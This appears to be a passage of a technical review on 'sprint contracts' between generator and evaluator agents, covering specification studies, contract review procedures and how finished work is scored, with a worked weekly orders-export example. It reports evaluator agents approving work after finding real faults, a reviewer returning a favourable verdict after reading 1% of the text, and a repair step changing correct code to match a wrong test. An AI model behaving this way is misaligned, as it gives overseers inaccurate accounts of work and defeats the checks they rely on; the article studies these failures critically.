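A simple comparison shows a large, statistically clear difference between the groups. In a model that adjusts for the task, the explicit group's expected failures were 0.48 times those of the group without a specification (95% interval 0.24 to 0.93). This result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The hidden tests also favour the longer template somewhat, because they check the same kinds of rule that its headings prompted people to consider.

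Onagh and Nayebi tried to identify which elements of a specification helped most. Functional requirements, invariants and prohibited behaviour were most strongly associated with passing tests, with odds ratios of 2.80, 2.62 and 2.62. But these elements appeared together in the longer template, so the study can't reliably separate their effects. Acceptance criteria were associated with worse results (odds ratio 0.37), which would count against sprint contracts if the criteria were the cause. The researchers suspect that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation may be that the light template has a heading for them and the longer one, as printed, does not.

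Explicit specifications improved calibration less than the paper's summary suggests. People without a specification overestimated their program's pass rate by about 23 points. People with explicit obligations underestimated theirs by 22, so their estimates were about as far off, but in the safer direction. Before the change, people using the light template made the most accurate predictions. Listing every rule a program might break probably makes someone check it more carefully, which is useful in a reviewer, but it did not help these participants judge how good their code was.

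In the second phase, each participant received a new requirement, either that Friday meetings start no later than 15:00 or that at least one resource stay unallocated. The two groups with templates updated their specifications before they revised the code. The change broke features that had previously worked in two programs from the first group, two from the second and four from the third. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit obligations led to more frequent but shallower regressions. Their averages work out to roughly two broken tests in the first group, nine in the second and four in the third, so the regressions were shallower only when compared with the light template. With only eight affected programs, none of these differences is reliable.

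The experiment has other limits. It used ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, on tasks that took less than an hour, and participants prompted the model by hand instead of handing the job to an agent. They also left much of what they had written in the templates out of their prompts. Those with the longer template mentioned 60% of its contents, and those with the light one 45%. A harness can avoid this loss by giving the generator the whole contract.

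### Whether newer models need the rules spelled out

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested five models from September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. He wrote 50 programming tasks of the kind found in banks, insurers and hospitals, and gave each task to each model twice, once alone and once after a fixed 267-word specification, for a total of 500 outputs. He registered his hypotheses and analysis in advance and kept the first complete answer every time, so he could not pick the results he liked.

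The specification describes what must be true of the code and leaves its structure and style open. Money must be stored as decimal numbers or whole cents, because binary floating-point numbers cannot represent most cent amounts exactly. A payment request that arrives twice must take effect only once. Dates must include a time zone. Hardly any of these requirements appear in the tasks themselves.

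Nine small programs then searched the code for nine specific defects. They found 148 in the code written from the task alone and 23 in the code written with the specification. The two versions did not differ in 150 of the 250 pairs, and the version written with the specification was better in 95 of the other 100. Models that were less careful by default improved more. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 defects to 9, while GPT-5.6-Sol went from 12 to 4.

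Dhuri wrote the specification, the tasks and the checkers, and the checkers look for exactly what the specification forbids. So he also ran Bandit, an independent security scanner, which found 53 issues of medium or high severity without the specification and 11 with it. Neither the checkers nor Bandit tests whether a program does its job, so a refund function could handle decimals correctly and still calculate the wrong refund. Sixteen files were cut off in transmission, which could hide defects, and 14 of them came from the condition with the specification. The result held for every model when Dhuri excluded the pairs containing those files.

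These are standing rules that a team can reuse for every task. A contract can refer to them and use its own criteria for what is specific to the job. In the orders export, the general rules would prevent the loss of a cent to rounding, but the contract would have to specify that the ledger needs invoices.

### Two results that point the other way

Many teams already give agents standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding tools load when they start. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding tool and model with and without such files. It used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of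 these differences was statistically significant, but the generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no benefit in 288 runs. According to Dhuri, those agents failed because they lacked the skill to implement the change, and knowing more about the project would not have helped.

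Dhuri argues that this doesn't really conflict with his own finding, because a typical instruction file explains how a team works, whereas his text states what must be true of the finished work. That may be right, but the way Gloaguen and colleagues built their new tasks suggests another reason. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite each one as a detailed description with sections for expected behaviour and the specification. An extra file adds little to a task that is already well specified. Dhuri saw the same effect on a small scale in two tasks whose own text stressed time zones. No model produced a defect on either task, with or without his specification.

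On this reading, the null result is a reason to avoid padding. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. A contract for the export should state the refund rule but can omit the overview of the repository.

The other objection is that a specification may work only because writing it makes the model think. Garg tested this in a study he describes in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (September 2026). On ten families of small, single-function tasks, two strong models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code directly and 92% when they wrote a specification first. They reached 95% when they reasoned about edge cases first without writing a specification, so the document itself added no measurable benefit.

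Garg gave a weaker model his harder task, a banking service with 20 invariants. The model scored 23.8% both when asked for code alone and when asked for a specification and code in a single prompt. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification first and then implemented it in a fresh step. A sprint contract also separates these steps, since the generator starts building only after the contract is settled. But Garg had just four runs per condition (p ≈ 0.18), and the two-step process also gave the model an extra pass. A strong model that already did well on the task gained only about two points.

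Dhuri had no such control, so some of the effect he found could come from extra deliberation. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment has to vary a specification's content separately from the thinking it prompts.

### Content, format and planning

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, did this for the tests that a model writes to check code. Their main experiment used eight small functions, such as one that splits a sum of money and one that reads Roman numerals. The short request for each function left out some of its rules. Two Claude models wrote 48 drafts, of which 30 had bugs. One of the two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote tests for the drafts from different information, and the researchers counted how many of the buggy drafts those tests caught:

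| What the test writer received | Buggy drafts caught, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with an instruction to list the behaviours first and test each one | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the full rules, as a checklist with one test per rule | 30 |

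Nearly all the benefit came from knowing the rules. A checklist added a little, and planning without the rules barely helped. After the model had repaired the drafts, all 48 were correct with the checklist, compared with 60% when it was told to test edge cases.

This seems to contradict Garg, whose models did very well by reasoning alone. The likely explanation is that reasoning can recover a rule that follows from the task but not one that somebody chose. Reasoning about the orders export may well raise the question of what happens in a week without sales, but no amount of it will reveal that the clerk wants late refunds on separate rows. Haeri and Ghelichi's results fit this view. On eight algorithmic tasks, where the request determined the right answer, the models made no mistakes, so the rules could not improve the results.

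An evaluator without clear criteria can also make good work worse. On three of the trickier tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written with them never did. In another task, the test writer did not have the rule that durations leave out units that are zero, so it expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h". The repair step then changed the code to match the mistake.

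Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks that would show the effect, since every request in the main experiment hides something. They also found the effect with code from the Python standard library and other public projects, where they did not set the rules. A more serious limit for contracts is that the test writer received complete and correct rules. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid input, detection fell from 30 drafts to 6. Rules that a model worked out by itself from the request gave only part of the benefit.

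An agent can write better rules when it has more information. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), an agent at Google read existing source code and wrote down what each function requires, guarantees and leaves undefined before it wrote any tests. On 90 real bugs, this raised the detection rate over five runs by 9.8 percentage points, to 63.2%. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of cases when the agent's document contained the rule that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it did not. Some of that difference may arise because rules that are easy to write down are also easy to test. Writing a sprint contract is harder because there is no code to read yet.

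### Turning a wish into a criterion

Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a page of developer documentation, contrasts a vague criterion, "The data looks good", with a checkable one, "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". Two graders are much less likely to disagree about the second. A criterion has to be checkable, but it also has to fail when the user would be unhappy with the result. The rejected orders export would have passed a criterion like the CSV one, because its $120 was a valid number in a valid column.

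One way to write a testable criterion is to ask what somebody could observe if the goal were met, then name a specific case and its expected result. InfoQ's article has an example from Garg's banking service. The business rule is that a transfer must never leave an account with a negative balance. The testable version is that when the amount exceeds the available balance, the service rejects the transfer and writes no ledger entry. This version specifies when the rule applies, what should happen and what must not happen.

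A tester can easily choose the wrong situation to test. Haeri and Ghelichi describe a function that cuts a list into pieces and requires a size of at least 1. The test writer tried a size of 0, which the code already rejected, and so missed that the code accepted −1. A criterion that includes an example leaves less to the tester's choice. For the same reason, a contract should supply test data that triggers every rule.

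Wishes about taste need a different treatment, because no single example can settle whether they have been met. Anthropic's engineer found that "Is this design beautiful?" got inconsistent answers and replaced it with questions about stated principles. For example, a page fails the originality criterion if it uses unmodified stock components or "purple gradients over white cards". He also gave the evaluator graded examples so that its scores would match his taste.

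The generator also sees the criteria, so their wording can affect its output. Including the criteria in the prompt improved Anthropic's designs on the first attempt, before any feedback. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look alike in a way the engineer had not foreseen. An adjective meant as encouragement can act as an instruction, which is another reason to describe a result without adjectives.

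There is no established number of criteria. Anthropic's contract for a single sprint had 27, but Dhuri cites research in which agents followed structural constraints less reliably as the number of constraints grew. It makes sense to focus the criteria on areas where the model is weak. Anthropic's engineer gave most weight to design quality and originality because Claude was already good at the technical side, and in Dhuri's study the most careful model gained least from the rules.

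### A contract for the orders export

The contract starts with an invented test week that uses every rule. On Tuesday the shop bills the $120 order as two invoices, of $80 and $40. On Wednesday it refunds $10 on an invoice from the week before, and on Thursday it refunds $15 on the $40 invoice. At 23:30 on Sunday it issues an invoice for $60. At 03:00 on Monday, just after the week ends, it refunds $5 on the $80 invoice.

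The success criteria are:

1. By 08:00 every Monday, the accounts team's folder contains a CSV file for the week that has just ended.
2. The test copy of the ledger imports the file for the test week without errors or manual edits, and then shows four new entries.
3. Each invoice from the week has exactly one row. The $120 order produces two rows.
4. That row shows the invoice amount minus any refunds made in the same week. The $40 invoice appears as $25.
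5. A refund on an invoice from an earlier week appears as a separate negative row. The test file has one such row, of −$10.
6. In every file, the amounts add up to the week's invoices minus the week's refunds, as given in the shop's own billing report. For the test week, the total is $155.
7. If an item could belong to either of two weeks, the date of the invoice or refund decides, and the week ends at midnight on Sunday, shop time. The $60 invoice is in the test file and the $5 refund is not.
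8. Running the script again for the same week must not leave a second file in the folder.

The contract also lists what it excludes: orders the shop has not yet invoiced, weeks before the first scheduled run, and the import into the live ledger, which the clerk does by hand. The evidence that listing exclusions helps is only indirect. When Haeri and Ghelichi's test writer had no rules for an unusual input, it made up an expected result and rejected correct code. Without these exclusions, an evaluator that reads "orders" in the original request might likewise report every order not yet invoiced as missing.

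Criteria 2 and 4 show the difference that wording makes:

| | Weak version | Bad result that could pass | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion 2 | The file is compatible with the ledger | A valid CSV file with the wrong columns | The test ledger imports the file without errors or manual edits and shows four new entries |
| Criterion 4 | Refunds are handled correctly | Full invoice amounts, with refunds in an extra column that the ledger ignores | The row shows the amount minus the same week's refunds, so the $40 invoice appears as $25 |

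Criterion 6 is the invariant. It applies to every file the script produces, so it can expose errors nobody thought to list, such as skipping the last hour of Sunday. The check works only because the total comes from a separate billing report. If the script calculated both sides of the comparison, it would leave the same invoices out of both, and the numbers would still match.

Criterion 7 settles a case that the clerk's rule left open. She had said a refund gets a negative row if its invoice is already in the ledger. At 03:00 on Monday, the week of the $80 invoice has ended, but the clerk has not yet imported the invoice into the ledger. The script could deduct the $5 refund from the invoice's row or put a negative row in the next file, and either would be defensible. Without the criterion, the generator would implement one and the evaluator might test for the other.

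## Reviewing and agreeing the contract

The eight criteria for the orders export are still only the generator's proposal. Before work starts, a second party has to read them and either object or agree. Anthropic and the buddyMe team have each published a procedure for this step. The procedures differ most in what happens when the two sides can't agree.

### The two published procedures

In Anthropic's harness, the generator and the evaluator negotiate each sprint in writing. One agent writes a file, and the other replies in that file or in a new one. According to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The harness regularly inserts the planner's specification into both agents' sessions as a common reference,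 but the planner takes no part in the negotiation.

buddyMe's evaluator works through a fixed list instead. It audits the six-part document on four points:

- Do the deliverables cover everything the user needs, including needs the user only implied?
- Can a check verify each success criterion?
- Does the plan have steps for every deliverable?
- Does the document name the likely points of failure?

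The two procedures compare as follows:

| Step | Anthropic | buddyMe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | The generator proposes one feature and the tests that should show it works | The generator writes a document for the whole task |
| Review | The evaluator challenges scope, tests and missing cases | The evaluator audits four points and gives a score from 0 to 1 with written feedback |
| Revision | The agents exchange files until they agree | The generator revises, for at most three rounds |
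| Approval | Both agents agree | The score is 0.8 or higher |
| No agreement | No published rule | The generator's latest version takes effect anyway |

The evaluator can check three of buddyMe's four points by reading the criteria and comparing parts of the document, so a tidy contract for one row per order would pass all three. The fourth point is whether the deliverables cover implied needs. To judge that, the evaluator has to guess what those needs are, as the generator did when it wrote the draft.

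A reviewer also has to stand by its objections. Anthropic's engineer watched early versions of the evaluator find real problems in finished work, persuade themselves that the problems were minor, and approve the work. Over several rounds, he read the evaluator's logs, found where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its prompt. The same agent reviews the contracts, so it will probably be just as lenient with them until the team has tuned its prompt.

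### Approving by score

buddyMe originally required both a score of at least 0.8 and an explicit "approved". The evaluator often gave a score of 0.8 and withheld approval. Wang and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency, dropped the explicit approval, and concluded that language models reason more reliably with numbers than with categories.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The conflict does not show which of the two answers was right, and Wang and colleagues do not report comparing the disputed plans with any independent judgment. An evaluator that gives 0.8 but refuses approval may have sensibly rejected an otherwise good document because of one serious gap, and the new rule turns that rejection into a pass. Anthropic's hard thresholds prevent this for finished work.

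Broader evidence suggests that whether yes-or-no answers or scores are more reliable depends on the system. *OneCodeReviewBench* (Mohebifar and Bit, 2026) gave ten systems 1,968 questions about code that called for a yes or no, a category, or a score from 0 to 3. On the yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's system reached 81.3% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, and Microsoft's reached 64.1%. Microsoft's system did better on the scores, with an average error of 0.43 levels against 0.52 for OpenAI's. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark's questions had known answers, unlike "is this plan good enough?"

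How narrow the question is may matter more. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents review design proposals, three judge models each answered 39,698 narrow yes-or-no questions three times. All nine answers matched for 86% of the questions. A single answer also agreed with a human reviewer about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other, roughly 90% of the time. A harness could therefore ask the evaluator about one criterion at a time, for example "Would this check fail if the file left out Sunday night's invoices?" A single bad answer would then block the contract, regardless of the average.

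### What buddyMe's trial found

Wang and colleagues tested their review procedure on five tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Score | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive landing page | 1 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Data analysis script | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Technical blog post | 2 | 0.70, then 0.88 | Yes |
| REST API design | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Vue dashboard | 3 | 0.78 | No, adopted anyway |

They report that 80% of tasks passed in the first round, but the table shows three out of five, or 60%. The 80% figure matches the share that reached agreement within three rounds.

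The other headline figure, that the review catches requirement omissions in 20% of complex tasks, is based on one case out of five. In that case, the evaluator noticed that the plan for the blog post had no step for producing charts. With so few cases, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Even a precise figure would not show how many omissions the evaluator missed. To find out, someone else would have to examine the contracts it approved, including the three that passed immediately.

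The blog post's rise from 0.70 to 0.88 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The evaluator criticised a plan, the generator revised it, and the evaluator then scored it higher. That shows the generator can satisfy the evaluator, but the paper gives no score for the blog post itself. The only finished product with a score is a travel guide, which is not one of the five tasks.

The Vue dashboard went ahead without agreement after its plan scored 0.78, just short of the 0.80 pass mark. Wang and colleagues present this as the fallback working correctly, but they don't report what the evaluator objected to or how the dashboard turned out. When buddyMe's agents discuss finished work, the framework treats a change of up to 0.05 between rounds as consensus, so by its own standard 0.78 and 0.80 are practically the same score. A team can't tell from the score alone whether the evaluator's complaint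 was trivial or fatal.

Above all, the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the review improves the finished work.

### Two models can share one misreading

The user doesn't approve the contract in either procedure. The contract can therefore move far from the request, as it did with Anthropic's retro game maker. The user asked in one sentence for a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviours and a playable test mode. The planner was told to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so its specification also included music, an AI level designer and games that users could export and share by link. The evaluator then held the generator to that specification.

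The engineer was pleased with the additions, but if a planner misread "orders", the same arrangement would pass on the mistake just as faithfully.

An attentive evaluator might still notice something was missing. *SLR-Eval* provides the best evidence on how often that happens. Its 58 tasks come from Linux, Kubernetes, Python and four other open-source projects where contributors must publish a design proposal before a major change. Each agent received the original proposal, the code and, for most projects, a record of earlier discussions, and had to list the proposal's faults and suggest revisions. The researchers compared its answers with the faults the projects' own experts had raised and the changes those experts had agreed on.

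One proposal for Kubernetes, which distributes programs across a cluster of machines, would let an application divide its processes into groups and start each group only when there was room for the whole group. The experts pointed out that the proposal didn't specify whether one group could start while another from the same application had no room.

Omissions made up 58% of the faults that experts found, and agents were worse at finding them than at finding ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that would not work. On average, the 23 agents caught 22.8% of the omissions. They did worst on faults of scope, rationale and high-level decisions, where they met 11.1% of the criteria. This weakness matters in contract review because a reviewer needs to notice what is missing as well as check what the contract contains.

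The averages include small, cheap models. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1 overall, about twice the mean, so it would probably catch more omissions. At a lower setting, the same model scored 0.274 for about a tenth of the cost, which suggests that lowering the effort setting is a poor way to save money on contract review. But higher effort did not improve every model's score, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent.

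The standard is also higher than a sprint contract needs. The average discussion had 15 reviewers and 94 comments, and few experts would have found everything the group did on their own. The benchmark also gives no credit for valid objections that the experts did not raise. A contract for a weekly file is much smaller than a change to Kubernetes, so an agent should find a larger share of its gaps. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a second model will add what the first left out.

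An evaluator may also find a gap in the contract but fail to fix it. When agents in SLR-Eval correctly identified a fault, their proposed revisions met only 47% of the related criteria. An evaluator may therefore notice that the contract has no rule for late refunds, then agree with the generator on the wrong rule.

### Choosing a different reviewer

One remedy is to run the evaluator on another company's model, which may make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this. It found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared more errors. But errors were also more strongly correlated among accurate models, so two leading models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

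Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a different model can help. If two reviewers make errors at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong on the same item is

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The rest comes from their correlation, and a less similar reviewer can reduce only that part.

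They tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether fixed claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another.

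The formula gives a rough estimate of how many unstated needs both agents would miss when agreeing a contract. Suppose the generator and the evaluator each overlook 77% of these needs, about the rate at which SLR-Eval's agents missed omissions. With a correlation of 0.36, both would overlook 66% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that only to 64%. If each agent instead overlooked half of the needs, with the correlation still at 0.36, both would overlook 34%. The correlations come from a different kind of task, so the exact numbers mean little, but a more capable reviewer should help far more than one that is merely different from the generator.

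An experiment on finished work supports the same conclusion. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, one of which was a missing function. Claude, reviewing in a new session, caught 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4 caught 21%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17%. Changing the reviewing model made little difference to how many missing functions it caught, although GPT-5.4 did catch 58% of the factual errors.

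One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of all planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from Claude. The 56.7% is also the mixed pair's best result, and other combinations of runs found as little as 44.7%.

These models are old by late 2026. In a newer and smaller pilot, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to 20 development tasks. On eight tasks, the reviewer raised a point that would substantively improve the answer. A Claude model judged which points met that standard, and the pilot had no same-company reviewer for comparison. It therefore shows that a second agent can find real problems, but not that the agent has to come from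 another provider.

### What the reviewer should see

The evaluator could also read the user's original request alongside the planner's specification, and object if the specification adds a feature the user didn't ask for or omits one they did. This would catch changes made after the request, but not gaps in the request itself, such as the missing ledger.

Song's experiment found no clear gain from showing reviewers the request. GPT-5.4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it, and the two Gemini models did slightly better without it. But the planted errors were faults in the work itself, such as wrong facts and contradictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch a misread request.

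The evaluator needs evidence of what is needed, such as the ledger's import template and the clerk's answers. It probably should not see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson report that their team tried giving the critic the builder's full record but preferred a structured handover, because the reasoning can also pass on the builder's mistaken confidence.

Repeated rounds raise a similar problem. An earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), found that a second review in the same session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a new session. Contract rounds are somewhat different because the evaluator reads a changed document each time. Even so, a harness can easily have the final version reviewed in a new session that doesn't include the earlier discussion.

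### Sign-off and escalation

None of these changes brings in anyone who knows what the user needs, so a person has to be involved. Prabaker and Wilson describe a simple checkpoint at which the harness pauses, hands control to a person, takes in their message and continues. Frostyard's *plan-reviewer*, a tool for software teams, combines several of the remedies. The reviewing agent reads the plan and the original issue, and teams commonly run it on GitHub Copilot instead of the default Claude to get a different perspective. By default, it writes its critique for a human, who decides what to do.

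None of the studies above compares contracts that a user has approved with contracts that only models have approved. The argument for user sign-off is that two agents with the same documents can't detect the requirement gap.

Sign-off can also become a formality. Few users would carefully read a contract as long as the one for the game maker's level editor, let alone one for every sprint, and an agent working overnight would have to wait for a reply. It is more realistic to split the review between the evaluator and the user. The evaluator checks whether each criterion is testable and whether its test would catch bad work. The user reviews a sample of the output and a short list of choices the agents made without evidence.

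The harness also needs a rule for disagreements. buddyMe's forced adoption keeps the work moving, but it allows building to start without agreement. Xu and Chen found similar errors in their own software, which had counted some failed reviews as complete. In one case the reviewer returned a favourable verdict after receiving only 1% of the text, and in another it crashed after writing its verdict. Their repaired version records each kind of failure separately and never treats it as a clean review. A contract stage should do the same, so that a contract isn't approved just because a failed review raised no objections.

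Escalating to a person is a better default than forced adoption, and it need not happen often. In buddyMe's trial, it would have interrupted one task in five. Some disputes should go to a person before the round limit. Two agents can settle whether a test is too weak, but if they disagree about what the accounts team wants, more rounds won't give them the answer. When nobody is available, the generator can build the undisputed parts and leave the objection in the contract, so whoever judges the result knows the point was never agreed.

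### One review round on the orders export

The evaluator for the orders export runs on a strong model and receives the draft contract, the original request, the import template and the clerk's earlier answers. It writes three objections into the file:

| Objection | Who can settle it | Change to the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion 2: the test ledger does not contain the older invoice, so the test can't show whether the ledger accepts a second row for an existing invoice | The agents | The test ledger must already hold the previous week's invoices |
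| Criterion 8: the check would pass if a second run replaced the correct file with an empty one | The agents | After a second run on unchanged data, the folder holds one file with the same contents |
| Criterion 1: a file must appear every week, but no criterion covers a week without invoices or refunds | The clerk | Open |

The generator accepts the two changes to the tests. Under buddyMe's rule, the evaluator might have given the original draft 0.85, since most of it was sound, and the work would have started with all three faults uncorrected.

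The harness also requires the generator to note where each criterion came from. Most point to the import template or to something the clerk said. The 08:00 deadline has no source, because the generator made it up.

The clerk therefore receives a short message with the sample file for the test week, asking what the file should contain in a week with no activity and whether 08:00 on Monday is early enough. She wants a file with only the header row, so that she can tell a quiet week from a failed run. She also says she loads the ledger at 07:30, so the deadline becomes 07:00. The evaluator had not objected to 08:00, because the time was specific and easy to test.

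## Measuring the result against the contract

Once the clerk and the two agents have agreed the contract for the orders export and the generator has written the script, somebody has to decide whether the script meets the criteria. Anthropic's evaluator judges a finished application by using it, while buddyMe's combines six scores into one. Outcomes, a feature Anthropic released in May 2026, grades the work against a rubric that the user supplies. The systems also differ in whether high marks on other criteria can make up for a failure, which can determine whether a useless file passes.

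### Using the finished application

Anthropic's evaluator tests the running application against the contract's criteria. It controls a browser with Playwright, a web automation tool, and also tests the server and database. It reports any departure from the contract as a bug. A sprint that misses any hard threshold fails, and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong. With 27 criteria for the level editor alone, the findings were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

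This kind of testing catches faults that are easy to miss in code or screenshots. When a single agent built the retro game maker without an evaluator, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to key presses. The full harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that worked. Prabaker and Wilson describe a server whose routes, the rules that match web addresses to functions, were in the wrong order. The code passed the unit tests but could have broken the application in production. Similarly, METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed automated tests.

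The evaluator stayed useful after Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. In a music production program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. A round later, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. That button would have passed a criterion such as "the program has a record button".

Early versions of the evaluator were much worse. They excused the faults they found, and they tested superficially without probing edge cases, so subtler bugs got through. The engineer reduced these problems by reading logs and rewriting the prompt. Prabaker and Wilson call reading logs their main way of debugging. They also saved the logs to files so that another agent could inspect them and suggest changes to the prompt. They watch an evaluator at first and let it run unattended only once it is reliable.

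Anthropic has not published error rates from before and after tuning, and the standard for the tuning was one engineer's judgment. An evaluator for the orders export would need tuning against the clerk's judgment instead, for example with past files she accepted or sent back.

Even the tuned evaluator missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs deep inside features. In the design experiments, its scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so it makes sense for a harness to keep the earlier versions.

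The evaluator cannot check some qualities. It could use the music program to set a tempo and lay down a melody, but it could not judge how the music sounded, because Claude cannot hear. People who listened found the program well developed but the music poor. An evaluator needs a way to report that it could not check something. *WebGameBench* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, has its evaluator mark each item as passed, failed or unverified. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) accepts a verdict on how a web page behaves only with evidence from running the page.

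### Turning six scores into one

buddyMe also starts by running what it can. It finds the file that starts the program, runs Python code for up to 30 seconds, and records the output and any errors. For a web page, it checks only the structure. It cannot verify programs that need a database or another external service offline, which rules out the orders export.

The evaluating model then scores the work from 0 to 1 on six dimensions and gives a sentence of evidence for each. Ordinary code calculates the total, because Wang and colleagues trust the model's judgment more than its arithmetic. With weights *w* and scores *s*, the formula is

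*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₆*s*₆

Their worked case is a travel guide to Beijing for 17 May, delivered as a web page:

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Truthfulness | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 |
| Tool accuracy | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Output quality | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Error recovery | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Efficiency | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
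| Total | 1.00 | | 0.820 |

The framework gives a score of 0.82 a B grade. Wang and colleagues report no human rating of the guide, and a structural check cannot show whether its weather forecast was right.

The contract has a limited effect on this total, mainly through task completion, which has a weight of 0.30. Tool accuracy, error recovery and efficiency, which describe how the agent worked, together have a weight of 0.35. The evaluator's counts of deliverables and criteria met go into a separate field.

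Before the score is final, a second agent called the Defender argues for the agent that did the work. It accepts the evaluation or objects in at most 200 characters, and the evaluator may then change its scores. The Defender accepts about 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues say the exchange reduces both unfair criticism and over-generous scoring. It plausibly reduces unfair criticism, but the Defender has no reason to challenge a score that is too high, and no agent argues for the user.

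### What an average can hide

Suppose buddyMe's evaluator could score the original orders export, the one with a row per order. It might give 0.5 for task completion, since the file arrives every week and lists every order but the ledger can't use it. The script is tidy and nothing in the file is false, so it gives 0.95 for everything else:

0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.150 + 0.665 = 0.815

That is almost the same as the travel guide's score. Wang and colleagues publish no minimum score for finished work, but the export's score would pass the 0.8 they require of plans.

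The export does much worse when checked directly against the contract. Its file for the test week has two rows, for $120 and $60, but the ledger needs four. The export meets three of the eight criteria: the file arrives on time, a second run leaves no extra file, and Monday's $5 refund is correctly absent, though only because the export leaves out all refunds.

Counting criteria can mislead too. Suppose a revised script gets every row and amount right but writes the dates in a format the ledger rejects. It meets seven of the eight criteria, but the clerk still can't load the file. If the evaluator scores task completion at 0.875 and leaves the other scores at 0.95, the total is 0.93.

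Several benchmarks from 2026 have rules to prevent this. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), failing a must-pass criterion caps the score below full credit, for example at 0.60. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) does not let the total exceed the lowest score on any critical dimension. *Agents' Last Exam* has the strictest rule, a precondition that sets the score to zero if it fails. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a program for a cutting machine must pass a collision check before the shape it cuts earns any credit. Applied to the two versions of the export, the rules give these scores:

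| Rule | One row per order | Right rows, wrong date format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 0.815 | 0.93 |
| At most 0.60 if the ledger import fails | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| At most the task completion score | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Zero if the ledger import fails | 0 | 0 |

Capping the total at the task completion score still lets the file with the wrong dates pass, because the task completion score is itself an average over eight criteria. A hard threshold has to apply to the specific thing the user can't do without, which here is the import. Anthropic's thresholds apply to broad categories such as functionality, and its article does not explain how missing one contract criterion affects them.

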